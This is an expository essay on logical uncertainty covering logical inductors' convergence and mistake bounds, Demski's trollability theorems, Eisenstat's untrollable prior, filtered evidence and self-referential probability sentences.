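If a designer still keeps certainty about true Π1 sentences and accepts the weak form of coherence, the designer must tolerate low probabilities for some true Π2 sentences. Many useful claims are Π2 sentences, such as "this program halts on every input" and "the server eventually answers every request it receives".

However, a server that takes a billion years to answer satisfies the second claim. Customers want something like "every request gets an answer within 10 seconds". This is a Π1 claim, because for any one request a program can simulate the server for 10 seconds' worth of steps and check whether it has answered. The deadline can vary between requests. It could be n² steps for request number n, or 2ⁿ steps, or anything else that a program can calculate from n. A reasoner that is certain of every true Π1 sentence is therefore certain of every true guarantee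 with a calculable deadline, and only claims without one are at risk.

One could also bound the number of requests, as in "each of the next billion requests gets an answer within 10 seconds". A program can check that outright. Mercier and colleagues consider restricting probabilities to sentences in which every quantifier has a bound, which would make certainty about all the true ones computable. They reject the restriction as "draconian" because they want a language for science, and scientists don't usually say how many electrons a law covers. The restriction looks reasonable for a server with a known lifetime.

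Adding a deadline makes a claim stronger, so the new claim may be false when the original is true. If a server always answers but sometimes takes 11 seconds, the claim that it always answers within 10 seconds is false. Often nobody knows what deadline to set. Someone who believes the twin prime conjecture may have no firm view on how far beyond n one has to look for the next pair, and a proof that a program always halts may not give any usable estimate of when. For any true Π2 sentence, a program can in principle calculate a deadline for each n by searching for a suitable m and counting the steps the search takes. But to know that this calculation always finishes, one would already have to know that the original sentence is true.

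## A convergence time that no program can compute

A logical inductor's price for each sentence eventually converges. Anyone using the price would want to know how long to wait until it stays within, say, 25 cents of its final value, but no program can compute this for every sentence.

Suppose a program W could take any sentence and return a day from which onward the sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its limit. The prices are computable, so another program could run W and calculate the price on that day, which would approximate the limit to within 25 cents. But the limiting prices form a coherent distribution, and by the inseparability lemma no program can approximate a coherent distribution that closely for every sentence, so W can't exist.

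The argument doesn't involve traders and applies to any program whose estimates converge to a coherent distribution, including Demski's 2012 algorithm. It also rules out a fixed waiting period, such as one trillion days, because a program can return the same number for every sentence. On every day, some provable or refutable sentence has a price that is wrong by at least 50 cents.

For any maximum length, there are only finitely many sentences, so some day is late enough for all of them. But no single program can compute an upper bound on that day for every maximum length, because that bound could then serve as W.

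The theorems about sequences of sentences have the same problem. If a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the price of φₙ on day n tends to \$1. Such a list can repeat a single theorem forever. So a program that could compute when prices become accurate along any such list, whether its sentences are all provable or all refutable, could also compute when the price of any single provable or refutable sentence becomes accurate.

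### What an asymptotic guarantee is worth

A critic argued on Tumblr that the 2016 paper on logical induction had proved too little. The critic was wary of logging in to a research forum through Facebook, so Tarn Fletcher linked to the post there. At least one commenter thought Fletcher had written it. The critic then joined the discussion as IAFF User 240.

User 240 objects that the logical induction criterion is too weak, but doesn't dispute the theorems or complain that the algorithm is slow. A market meets the criterion if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profit, however long the market takes to correct the mistake that a trader is profiting from. User 240 compares two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and then 1.414216, which is right to five decimal places.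 The other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. It also eventually gets as close as one likes, but User 240 describes it as "just trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria".

The concern is that logical induction resembles the second method. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues adds traders gradually, so on any given day only finitely many have affected the prices. To know whether today's price for a theorem is good, one has to know whether the trader that would profit from a bad price has been added yet.

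If the algorithm stopped adding traders after the trillionth, the paper's theorems would no longer follow, because they rely on the whole infinite list, as IAFF User 240 points out. Yet if at most one trader joins each day, no price in the first trillion days would change. One commenter, a researcher who had extended the idea to forecasting, thought User 240 had overstated the damage, since each guarantee depends on particular traders and survives if they are among the first trillion. User 240 answered that only finitely many of the infinitely many guarantees would survive, and that one would have to return to the mathematics to find out which.

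The forecasting researcher's main defence was that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic. The paper gives an existence proof, and a practical method may come later from other work. For example, finding the neural network that best fits a set of data is intractable in the worst case, but gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, often works well. Logical induction might also have efficient variants that work on some large natural class of problems.

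Another commenter found logical induction more worrying than these comparisons suggest. An asymptotic result is encouraging if results of its kind usually come with good finite ones. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps on an input of size n is too slow to use, but it is a reason to hope for a faster one. If a problem is known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, though, an exponential-time algorithm does not suggest that the problem is easy in practice. The commenter saw logical induction as a similar case, with computability in place of speed. No program can compute how long logical induction must run before its probabilities are close to their limits.

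I find this convincing as an answer to the analogy with slow algorithms, but less so for the analogy with learning, because learners in general can't guarantee when they will reach the right answer. Suppose two theories of the weather make the same predictions for the next million days and different ones afterwards. Until day 1,000,001, nobody can tell from the weather which theory is right. The forecasting researcher made this point about Bayesian inference, where the time needed depends on how probable the right hypothesis was at the start.

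Another commenter explained why one can't require that there be a day after which no trader makes much money. A trader's program might happen to contain three consecutive digits of π from far beyond what the market can calculate. The market should price each of the thousand possibilities at about a tenth of a cent, so the trader turns \$1 into \$1,000 by betting on the right one. There will be traders like this on every future day, and their profits don't show that the market reasoned badly.

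### Counting mistakes without dating them

The same commenter proposed putting a bound on how many mistakes a market makes instead of on when it makes them. Learning theorists call this the mistake bound model.

Take a fast program that lists one theorem a day, and a trader that buys a share in the day's theorem whenever the price is below 90 cents. Each share will eventually pay \$1, so every purchase gains at least 10 cents. If the trader's total profit can't exceed \$100, it can make at most 1,000 purchases. The market therefore prices at most 1,000 of the theorems below 90 cents. (The trader's orders have to vary continuously with the price, so it must also buy part of a share at prices just above 90 cents. Those purchases are profitable too, so the limit of 1,000 still holds.)

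If the market has priced a million theorems, at most a thousand of those prices were this bad. A theorem picked at random therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being badly priced, but the badly priced theorems could be the thousand that mattered most.

The limit on profit comes from the algorithm's big trader, whose gain is a weighted sum of the small traders' gains and never exceeds a dollar. Each small trader has a limited budget, so for any one trader, the weighted losses of the others are limited too. If those losses can't exceed another dollar, the trader's weighted gain is at most \$2, and if its weight is 1/50, its actual gain is at most \$100. The forecasting researcher gave a general formula of this kind, which caps a trader's profit at the weighted total of all budgets divided by that trader's weight.

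The paper doesn't present its results this way, but the commenter who proposed counting thought one could extract such limits from the proofs with little extra work. The limits apply to the algorithm but not to every logical inductor, since an inductor that starts with a million days of nonsense prices may make a million mistakes.

They also depend heavily on the weights. A natural choice is to halve a trader's weight for every extra bit in its program, so that simple strategies count for more. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so the trader can make a profit of at most about \$2 million and the market can make at most about 21 million mistakes. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 2.5 × 10³¹ mistakes. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, so a trader with any interesting strategy would probably need a longer program. The limit would then be worthless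 for any realistic number of days.

A designer with a finite budget could instead choose 1,000 useful traders and give each a weight of 1/1,000. Under the same assumption about losses, none could make more than \$2,000, so the trader in the example could find at most 20,000 mistakes. This bound is small enough to be useful, which supports IAFF User 240's view that the choice and order of traders would determine whether such a method worked well in practice. The criterion leaves that choice open. User 240 thought the criterion might still serve as a sanity check, though perhaps one that excludes the wrong failures.

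Guarantees about one trader at a time can still cover many strategies. The commenter who proposed counting noted that a single polynomial-time trader can search for proofs in several ways while betting against incoherent prices on a growing set of sentences. If that trader is among the designer's thousand, one limit applies to its combined profit from all these bets. The same commenter doubted that a practical algorithm would look much like the one in the paper, partly because finding each day's prices is so hard.

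### When the proof comes late, or never

The calculation that gave 1,000 mistakes leaves out the delay before proofs arrive. The limits on profit apply only to traders with limited budgets, and until a theorem's proof appears on the list, such a trader has to count the price of a share as money it could lose.

With a budget of \$1, the trader can hold only one 90-cent share at a time. It can't buy another until the theorem behind that share is proved, and meanwhile the market can misprice every theorem without the trader making any more profit.

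Suppose the proof of the theorem listed on day n arrives on day 2ⁿ. The trader buys on day 1 and is paid on day 2, when it buys again. Its next three purchases are on days 4, 16 and 65,536. The proof for the last of these arrives on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The limit of 1,000 purchases still holds, but the price could be bad on every day that any reasoner will ever see. A larger budget lets the trader hold more shares while it waits, but that budget also runs out.

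The theorem that these prices tend to \$1 still holds, because a market that made such mistakes forever would eventually pay out on infinitely many purchases. But we can infer few mistakes from few purchases only if proofs arrive reasonably soon. This is awkward, because the main attraction of logical induction is that it's supposed to give good probabilities long before the proofs arrive. Daily weather is easier to forecast in this respect, since everyone finds out the next day whether it rained.

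Some sentences never get a proof or a refutation, such as the claim C that Peano arithmetic is consistent, if C is true. If the price of C settles at 90 cents, a trader that keeps buying C forever takes on ever more risk and never gets paid. Counting arguments based on proofs therefore don't limit how far the final price of such a sentence can be from the truth, and some true universal claims end up with prices close to zero.

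A logical inductor's limiting probabilities are useful for facts that follow a pattern. Suppose the language has symbols for whether it rains on day 1, day 2 and so on, and none of the axioms are about rain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's limiting probabilities dominate the universal semimeasure, an uncomputable predictor that gives every computable pattern some probability and simpler patterns more. This means that the inductor's limiting probability for any sequence of outcomes is at least some fixed positive fraction of the semimeasure's.

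Suppose a 100-bit program generates the actual pattern of rain, so the semimeasure gives every initial part of it a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the fixed fraction is 1/1,000, the inductor's limiting probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/1,000, or about 2⁻¹¹⁰. Whenever the limiting probabilities, given the weather on all earlier days, make a day's actual outcome less than 50% likely, the probability of the whole sequence so far falls by more than half. This can therefore happen on fewer than 110 days. The bound again doesn't show which days these are, and it applies to the limiting probabilities, which nobody can calculate.

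### Prices that swing back and forth

A trader can also profit from a price that keeps changing, without waiting for any proof. It buys a share when the price falls to 40 cents and sells it when the price reaches 60 cents. Each round trip gains 20 cents whether the sentence is true or false. If the trader's profit can't exceed \$100, the price can climb from 40 to 60 cents at most 500 times. (Because orders have to be continuous, the trader must buy and sell gradually around those prices, which raises the limit slightly.)

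The trader only has to react to the current price, not predict when the next swing will come. It never has much more than 40 cents at risk, and it gets its money back when it sells, so late proofs don't weaken the limit. Prices converge because a price that swung between 40 and 60 cents forever would give this trader unlimited profit.

The limit is much lower for ideal Bayesian reasoners. The probability they give a claim today equals the probability they expect, on average, to give it tomorrow, so by their own reckoning nobody can expect to profit from trading at those probabilities. The buy-low, sell-high trader gains 20 cents for every climb and loses at most 40 cents on a share it never manages to sell. Its expected gain is zero, so the expected number of climbs is at most 40/20 = 2. This bound is a case of an inequality that Joseph Doob used to prove that such sequences, called martingales,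 converge.

Doob's inequality is more a benchmark than a guarantee for a logically uncertain reasoner, because it assumes coherent probabilities, which no program can compute for all sentences. The corresponding bound for a logical induction algorithm depends on the weight it gives to the trader watching the sentence, which may be very low if the trader has to name a long sentence.

### Long quiet stretches

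A limit on the number of changes also gives some information about their timing, but not enough to determine when they end. Terence Tao calls the simplest result of this kind the finite convergence principle, and logicians call the property it describes metastability.

A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never decreases must converge. But it may stay at 0.2 for a billion steps and then jump to 0.9, so no constant period, however long, shows that it has stopped rising. If we divide the steps into blocks of 1,000, though, the sequence must rise by less than 0.1 in at least one of the first 11 blocks, because 11 rises of at least 0.1 would total at least 1.1. That block ends by step 11,000.

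The stretches can also get longer. To find a quiet stretch that lasts as long as all the time before it, someone can look at steps 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The sequence rises by less than 0.1 during at least one of the first eleven stretches, the last of which ends at step 2,048. If a program can compute the length of each new stretch, a program can also compute a step by which a quiet one must have occurred.

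A guarantee that a quiet stretch comes early reveals little about when a probability stops changing. For example, one reasoner gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards. Each probability changes at most once, so at least one of the first two stretches is completely quiet, whatever their lengths. But no program can compute, for every sentence, a time after which its probability stays fixed, because that program could be used to decide which sentences have proofs.

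A logical inductor's prices can fall as well as rise, so we have to count swings in both directions. Divide the range from \$0 to \$1 into ten bands, each 10 cents wide. If a price varies by at least 20 cents during a stretch, it must cross at least one whole band. Suppose that for each band, a trader that buys at the bottom and sells at the top can make at most \$100. The trader earns 10 cents each time the price crosses the band upwards, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The price can cross downwards at most 1,001 times, because it has to come back up between two falls. That makes at most 2,001 crossings per band, and 20,010 across all ten bands.

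So the price varies by 20 cents or more in at most 20,010 separate stretches, however long the stretches are. If a reasoner runs for a billion stretches of 1,000 days, the price varies by less than 20 cents in at least 99.99% of them. These figures guarantee nothing for a reasoner that runs for only 10,000 stretches, because the price could vary by 20 cents or more in every one.

A period in which the price barely moves doesn't show that the price is accurate. The price of a false sentence could stay at 70 cents for a million days because the refutation is long and no trader with enough weight has noticed the error. A steady price still gives a reasoner a stable opinion to plan with, which is enough for some purposes. A company that revises its plan whenever the price moves by 20 cents would rarely have to revise it, even if the plan rests on a mistake.

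### What remains with a deadline

Suppose a reasoner only cares about sentences that have a proof or refutation of at most a million characters. Whenever the list of theorems settles one of these sentences, the reasoner can ignore the market and assign 1 if the sentence is proved or 0 if it is refuted. In the standard example, the list settles all of them by day one million, so the waiting time, which no program can compute without the length limit, is at most a million days.

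The incomputability therefore came from allowing proofs of any length. No program can take a sentence that has a proof or refutation and calculate an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A bound on the length makes the search finite, but checking every possible proof of up to a million characters is still far beyond any computer. A reasoner still needs good probabilities before day one million, and computing the waiting time does not provide them.

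Part of the original argument still applies to a reasoner with limited resources. Take a reasoner that gives a final probability for any sentence of up to a million characters within a billion steps. Suppose its program is 100,000 characters long. Let Q be the do-the-opposite program for this reasoner, which prints 0 if the reasoner gives "Q outputs 1" a probability above 1/2 and prints 1 otherwise. Q is only slightly longer than the reasoner's program, so the sentence is within the allowed length. Whichever digit Q prints, the reasoner's probability is wrong by at least 1/2.

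Running Q takes somewhat more than a billion steps, so the reasoner could have found the answer with a little more time. But extending the deadline doesn't remove the problem, because a reasoner with a later deadline has its own Q. A reasoner could escape by storing the answers in a table, but a complete table for sentences long enough to describe Q would make the reasoner's program too long for Q to fit within the limit.

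Under the bounded result, a reasoner can't guarantee probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth on every sentence that a slightly longer computation would settle. A reasoner that gives "Q outputs 1" a probability of exactly 1/2 is off by 1/2, but it hasn't claimed to know the answer, and nothing in the argument prevents it from being right about half the time when it says 50%.

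## Proofs shown in a hostile order

Two reasoners who will eventually see the same theorems may hold very different opinions along the way, depending on which theorems they see first. Abram Demski imagines a "troll" who exploits this by showing a reasoner only true theorems with valid proofs, chosen to manipulate its opinion of some sentence S. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski proves that a troll can keep pushing a certain kind of reasoner's probability for S close to 0 and then close to 1, so that the probability never settles.

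The impossibility theorem concerns Bayesian reasoners, which start with a probability for every sentence. When such a reasoner learns a theorem T, its new probability for S is P(S and T) divided by P(T). Logical inductors don't update this way, and their prices do converge.

### How a true theorem lowers a probability

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/4 to each combination of S and another sentence B: both true, both false, only S true, only B true. The troll proves that S implies B, which rules out the case where only S is true. The other three cases are still equally likely, and S is true in one of them, so the probability of S falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn that this follows from the axiom of choice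 may come to doubt the axiom.

The troll needs only a provable B to which the reasoner, supposing S, gives a probability of at most 1/2. Because B is provable, "S implies B" is provable too, whatever S is about, so S doesn't need to have any surprising consequences.

The inseparability lemma guarantees that there is one. Otherwise the reasoner, supposing S, would give every provable sentence more than 1/2 and every refutable one less, which would sort them. (This assumes that the reasoner's program returns exact fractions. If it can only calculate to within a chosen margin, it may never find out on which side of 1/2 a probability lies, and the argument guarantees a B with a probability of at most 0.51, say. The troll then needs slightly more theorems.)

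Showing the reasoner "S implies B" removes at least half of the probability of S and none of the probability of "not S", so the odds of S fall by at least half. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and halve exactly each time, they go to 1 to 2, 1 to 4 and 1 to 8, and the probability of S goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. That probability is 1/1,025 after ten theorems and about one in a million after twenty. The troll needs a new B each time, but the updated reasoner is still a computable Bayesian, so the lemma still applies and another B always exists.

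To raise the probability of S, the troll uses the same trick on "not S". It finds a provable B that the reasoner thinks is at most 1/2 likely if "not S" is true, and shows the reasoner that "not S" implies B. This at least doubles the odds of S. If the odds exactly double each time, six such theorems take the probability from 1/9 through 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 to 8/9. If the reasoner never gives S a probability of exactly 0 or 1 while S is undecided, the troll can push the probability below 10%, then above 90%, then below 1%, then above 99%, and so on forever.

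If S has a proof, the swings end when the reasoner sees it. But Demski points out that the troll can make the reasoner almost certain that S is false right up to that moment.

These swings are consistent with Doob's inequality, by which an ideal Bayesian expects few of them, because that bound is an average over everything the reasoner thinks it might learn, weighted by its own probabilities. When the probability of S is 1/9, the reasoner gives only a 1/8 chance that all six of the statements that would raise it to 8/9 are true. After twenty swings between 1/9 and 8/9, it has learned a series of facts to which it originally gave less than one chance in 10¹⁸. The troll can arrange this because it knows which sentences are provable. A person in the reasoner's position would suspect that something was wrong with their probabilities, but a strict Bayesian can only keep updating.

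### Demski's coherence condition

Demski credits most of this simple version to Scott Garrabrant. The main theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* is about a reasoner that treats "T is provable", rather than T itself, as its evidence. Earlier theories of logical uncertainty usually used Bayes' theorem for ordinary observations and a separate rule to adjust probabilities when a proof appeared. Demski hoped to replace both with a single Bayesian update, so that a reasoner planning ahead would approve of how its later self would respond to proofs.

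The theorem makes three assumptions about the reasoner's probabilities:

- A program computes them.
- They are GLS-coherent.
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0.

GLS is a logic of provability. It contains general laws about what Peano arithmetic can prove, such as that if A and "A implies B" are both provable, then so is B. It also contains the principle that whatever is provable is true, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. GLS-coherent probabilities obey the usual rules of coherence, but with the laws of GLS in place of the theorems of arithmetic. A program can check what follows from GLS, so it can also assign GLS-coherent probabilities. But a GLS-coherent reasoner has a rather shallow grasp of arithmetic, because GLS treats any sentence that begins with "for every" as a single unit. The reasoner may not notice, for example, that "for every x, x = x" and "for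 every y, y = y" are equivalent.

Under these assumptions, the troll can lower the probability of S by lowering the probability of the claim "S is not refutable". If the claim's probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can always find a theorem whose provability at least halves the claim's odds. By the laws of GLS, S implies this claim, so the probability of S has to fall as well. The troll can raise the probability of S only if the reasoner gives some probability to S being provable. Demski shows that some undecidable sentences meet both conditions however many theorems the reasoner has seen, so the troll can make their probabilities swing forever.

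The trouble comes from computing one's probabilities and then updating them by Bayes' theorem on each theorem shown. Demski's unusual condition isn't the cause, since the simple version needs only ordinary propositional logic in place of GLS.

### Predicting the troll

At a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the reasoner's real mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If someone hands you only red balls from a ball pit, what you should conclude about the pit depends on whether they picked the balls at random. Similarly, a reasoner that expected the troll to produce evidence against S might not need to react to that evidence.

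In May 2016, Demski showed that expecting the evidence isn't enough. A predictable troll could go through a fixed list of all theorems, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and show the reasoner that S implies each one in turn. Each step multiplies the odds of S by the probability that the reasoner gives to the next Bₙ, given S and all the earlier theorems. A reasoner that predicted the list well would give probabilities close to 1, so each step would lower the odds only slightly. But the odds would still approach 0 unless it predicted so well that the product of all these probabilities stayed above some positive number.

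If the product fell towards 0.3 and no further, it would at some point be below 0.33. Given S and the theorems listed by then, the reasoner would assign a probability of at least 0.3/0.33, or about 0.91, to all the remaining theorems being true together. It would then give every theorem a probability above 0.9 and every refutable sentence a probability below 0.1, which the inseparability lemma rules out. The same argument works for any other positive number, so the product and the probability of S must both tend to 0.

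This troll does not need to be clever and may have much less computing power than the reasoner. However, the proof does not show how fast the product falls. A reasoner that predicted the list fairly well might lose only a few percentage points in a billion theorems.

A reasoner can also protect itself by proving each theorem before the troll gets to it, as long as the troll can't influence the order of its search. Demski thinks this only moves the problem to the reasoner's own search, because his main worry is that mathematicians may be "trolling themselves". Even without a troll, a reasoner has to look at theorems in some order, and a bad order could have the same effect.

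Even a short run of ordinary theorems can greatly change a reasoner's probabilities. Suppose a reasoner starts at 50% on each of ten sentences and treats them as independent, then learns that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on up to the tenth. Only 11 of the 1,024 combinations of true and false remain possible. The tenth sentence is true in ten of these and the first in only one, so their probabilities are now about 91% and 9%. If all ten had started at 70%, the tenth would have risen to 99.99%, even though the reasoner had received no direct evidence for it.

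### Does a reasoner have to be Bayesian about proofs?

In June 2016, Demski questioned his reasons for wanting GLS-coherence. He had argued that a reasoner planning for the case where it finds a proof of T should already account for T's consequences. But "T is provable" and "I will have a proof of T" are different claims, and a GLS-coherent reasoner can imagine its later self holding a proof of T although T isn't provable. So the update Demski had studied was not quite the one his argument required.

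He had also assumed that a reasoner that approves of its later self's plans must expect its later self to update by Bayes' theorem. A weaker kind of approval is enough, in which the reasoner only defers to its later self. If it learned that its later probability for S would be 70%, it would adopt 70% now. Deferring amounts to Bayesian updating if the reasoner can predict exactly how its later self will respond to each proof. A reasoner with limited resources usually can't, because its later self will have done calculations that it hasn't.

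This considerably weakens the case for applying Demski's trollability theorem to bounded reasoners. The argument for using Bayes' theorem to update on proofs depends on a kind of self-prediction that is easy only for reasoners with unlimited resources. A bounded reasoner may reasonably use some other rule, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

### A prior with a floor

Those who still want a Bayesian reasoner can change what it updates on. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), also by Demski, presents Sam Eisenstat's prior (a set of starting probabilities), which no troll can push beyond fixed limits.

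Eisenstat gives every sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The reasoner imagines a random process that builds a list of sentences one at a time. The process draws each sentence according to the weights, and draws again if the result contradicts the earlier sentences on the list by propositional logic. The probability of S is the chance that S ever appears on the list. Demski used a similar process in 2012, but Eisenstat's reasoner also uses the order of the list. If the fifth theorem it sees proved is T, it updates on "the fifth sentence on the list is T".

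Suppose S and "not S" each have weight 1/1,000. Until the announcements settle S, the chance that S comes next is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the troll has shown the reasoner. The same is true of "not S", so the probability of S must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%. In the earlier example, the ordinary Bayesian's probability for S was already below 0.1% after ten theorems and would have kept falling.

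The two reasoners interpret "S implies B" differently. The ordinary Bayesian thinks that B already has a truth value, which may well be "false", and that the theorem rules out the cases in which S is true and B is false. For Eisenstat's reasoner, B has no truth value yet. If S becomes true first, B must be true from then on, so "S implies B" lowers the probability of S only to the extent that "not B" might become true first.

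The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If nobody ever settles S, there is a finite set of unsettled sentences, including S and "not S", with enough weight that nature will almost certainly announce S or "not S" before any unsettled sentence outside the set. A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the troll eventually runs out of new relations between them to reveal. It can still connect S to sentences outside the set, but nature will almost certainly announce those sentences too late to affect S. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent.

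A program can calculate all these probabilities to any desired accuracy. The trollability theorem doesn't apply because the reasoner updates only on the fact that a theorem was announced, not on the theorem itself.

### What the floor is worth

The weights add up to 1, so at most 1,000 sentences can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. A reader of Demski's illustrated account of the prior objected that, for any level above zero, only finitely many sentences have a floor that high. The troll can still make the probabilities of all the others swing over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, though not forever. The reader found this especially unnatural for infinite families of similar sentences, such as the cases of a proof by induction, because the weights have to favour a few members over the rest.

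The limit to finitely many sentences is not much of an objection by itself for a reasoner that will only ever consider finitely many. The bigger problem is how few sentences can get a useful guarantee. To guarantee that a sentence's probability stays between 10% and 90%, the sentence and its negation each need a weight of 10%. Four such sentences use up 80% of the total weight, and a fifth would leave none for the rest of mathematics. If the weight instead halves with each extra bit of length, the lower bound on a 100-bit sentence's probability is too small to affect any decision.

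Above the floor, the troll may even work faster than it did against the ordinary Bayesian. Suppose S is long, so it has very little weight, and B is a short theorem the reasoner hasn't seen yet. Suppose also that B and "not B" have equal weight, and that we can ignore all other sentences. After "S implies B", nature will almost certainly announce B or "not B" long before it gets to S or "not S". Half the time it will announce "not B", which rules out S. The other half of the time, S still has an even chance. The probability of S therefore drops from 1/2 to about 1/4, while the ordinary Bayesian's dropped only to 1/3.

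Another objection is that the prior doesn't fit how mathematicians reason. Many computer scientists doubt that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), partly because so many ways it could have been true have turned out not to work. This treats P = NP as a question whose answer is already fixed, with each failure eliminating some of the cases in which the answer is yes. Eisenstat's reasoner escapes the troll precisely because it doesn't treat theorems this way. It also never learns that it is dealing with a troll, and after a million carefully selected theorems it still expects the next one to be drawn at random.

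### The troll's budget

A reasoner that stops after finitely many steps always has a last opinion, so "never settles" can't describe it. But its opinion can still swing widely after seeing only a few theorems, and finding those theorems takes a modest amount of computation.

If a reasoner needs up to a billion steps to calculate a probability, the troll can get a suitable B without searching by running Q, the do-the-opposite program for that reasoner. B is the true statement about which digit Q prints. Here Q uses the reasoner's probabilities given S and everything the reasoner has seen so far, so the reasoner gives B a probability of at most 1/2 on those assumptions. Running Q takes only slightly more than a billion steps, and the record of the run is a proof of B. With twenty runs, which take a little over twenty billion steps, the troll can lower the reasoner's probability for S from 1/2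 to about one in a million.

Q's proofs are long, however, and the reasoner has to check them. If each proof takes a billion steps to check and the reasoner then needs another billion to calculate its new probability, a budget of a trillion steps allows at most 500 theorems. A swing from 1/1,025 to 1,024/1,025 takes 20 theorems, so the budget allows at most 25 swings. The reasoner could also ignore any proof that takes more than a million steps to check, which would exclude this Q's proofs.

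The troll might then use a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. It multiplies two large primes to get a number N that ends in 1. The smaller prime could end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a reasoner that can't factor N can do no better than assign 25% to each. Suppose it ends in 3. The troll now proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the smaller prime factor of N ends in 3". If the reasoner regards Goldbach's conjecture and the factors of N as independent, its odds for the conjecture fall by three quarters. Ten such proofs, each using a different number, lower the conjecture's probability from 50% to about one in a million. If factoring is as hard as most people believe, this troll needs far less computing power than its victim. Demski had hoped for a reasoner that only a troll with more processing power could manipulate, though he thought one unlikely.

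This would not mislead any mathematician. The natural proof is to write down the two prime factors, and anyone who reads it learns how the smaller one ends, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. The theorem "S implies B" lowered the odds of S by removing the cases where S is true and B is false. Learning B also removes the cases where both are false, and if B was equally likely whether S was true or false, the odds of S return to their original value.

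The lemma guarantees that the troll has a provable B to use, so in the worst case the only available proof of "S implies B" may be a proof of B with one trivial step added. A reasoner that updates on every line of the proofs it reads will learn B too. But a reasoner short of time may hand its proofs to a separate checker and learn only that "S implies B" is correct, which leaves it vulnerable to the troll. Its designer could have the checker also report any unconditional results it finds, which takes little extra work. This doesn't help with theorems whose proofs use S. If the reasoner learns that S has a surprising consequence, and nobody knows whether the consequence is true, it probably should lower its probability for S.

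A finite troll is therefore quite possible, but its easiest attack works only if the reasoner discards information it already has. An unlucky order of theorems, like the chain of ten sentences, is harder to guard against because the proofs may contain nothing redundant.

### The honest salesman

People often meet selective but truthful informants outside mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Unless buyers can examine the box and count all the signs for and against a diamond, they have to think about why the arguer chose to mention this one.

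In simple cases, it is easy to account for how evidence was selected, and doing so can make a big difference. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and a listener thinks both equally likely. An informant tosses it ten times and reveals four of the results, all heads. If the informant picked these four tosses at random, the probability that the coin is biased rises to 84%. If the informant reveals every head and hides every tail, there were only four heads in ten tosses, and the probability falls to 7%. A listener who thinks both kinds of informant equally likely, and assumes that the first kind always reveals four tosses, ends up at 55%. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern.net, makes the same point about arguments. If people who want to convince you would use their best argument, and the one they give is weak, you should move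 away from their position.

The inseparability lemma applies again when the statements are mathematical and a listener tries to do this in full generality. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) considers a listener who trusts the speaker to be honest and gives some probability to every rule that a program could use to choose what to say. No program can compute this listener's beliefs if they are even minimally consistent.

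A single rule is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the speaker, Carol, might be working through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If she is, and she never says anything false, then every theorem is certain to be true because she will eventually say it, and every refutable sentence is certain to be false because she will eventually say its negation. Computing what to believe on this hypothesis would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. The listener faces this problem before Carol says anything, because believing that she is honest commits it to everything she will ever say.

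A time limit removes this kind of impossibility. A listener that only considers Carol's next thousand statements can compute them by running the rule, although this may take a long time. It can also restrict itself to a short list of rules, like the two kinds of informant in the coin example. Its conclusions will then be wrong if Carol's actual rule isn't on the list, and a clever arguer would presumably look for a rule that isn't on it.

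*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), a reply to Demski's post, gives a practical example. Two political camps each have an unknown number of reliable and unreliable sources. A reader persuaded by one camp will believe most of its sources and doubt most of the other's, so a single report might switch them from one set of beliefs to the other. According to the reply, working out when to switch is computationally intractable, because updating a large network of connected beliefs is intractable in general, even approximately.

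This is weak evidence about actual news readers. General hardness results concern the worst networks, and the reply doesn't define its network or prove that it is one of them, as a commenter pointed out. Another commenter noted that readers often don't have to rely on the two camps, because they can read a new law, a court ruling or a scientific paper themselves. A reader with an hour to spare can check only a few reports, but each check gives them a fact that neither camp selected.

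## Sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities

Some sentences cause trouble even without a troll, because their truth depends on the probability the reasoner assigns to them. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below 0.5". L can refer to itself because of the diagonal lemma, which resembles the trick that gave the program Q a copy of its own source code in the proof of the inseparability lemma. For any property that a language can express, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true if and only if that sentence has the property. A language with a symbol for the reasoner's probabilities therefore contains L.

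Let L be the sentence "L's probability is below 0.5." A coherent reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign any probability to L. Such a reasoner is certain of each probability it assigns, so if P(φ) is 0.3, it is certain that P(φ) is 0.3. If it gives L a probability below 0.5, it is certain that L is true, so L's probability should be 1. If it gives L a probability of 0.5 or more, it is certain that L is false, so L's probability should be 0.

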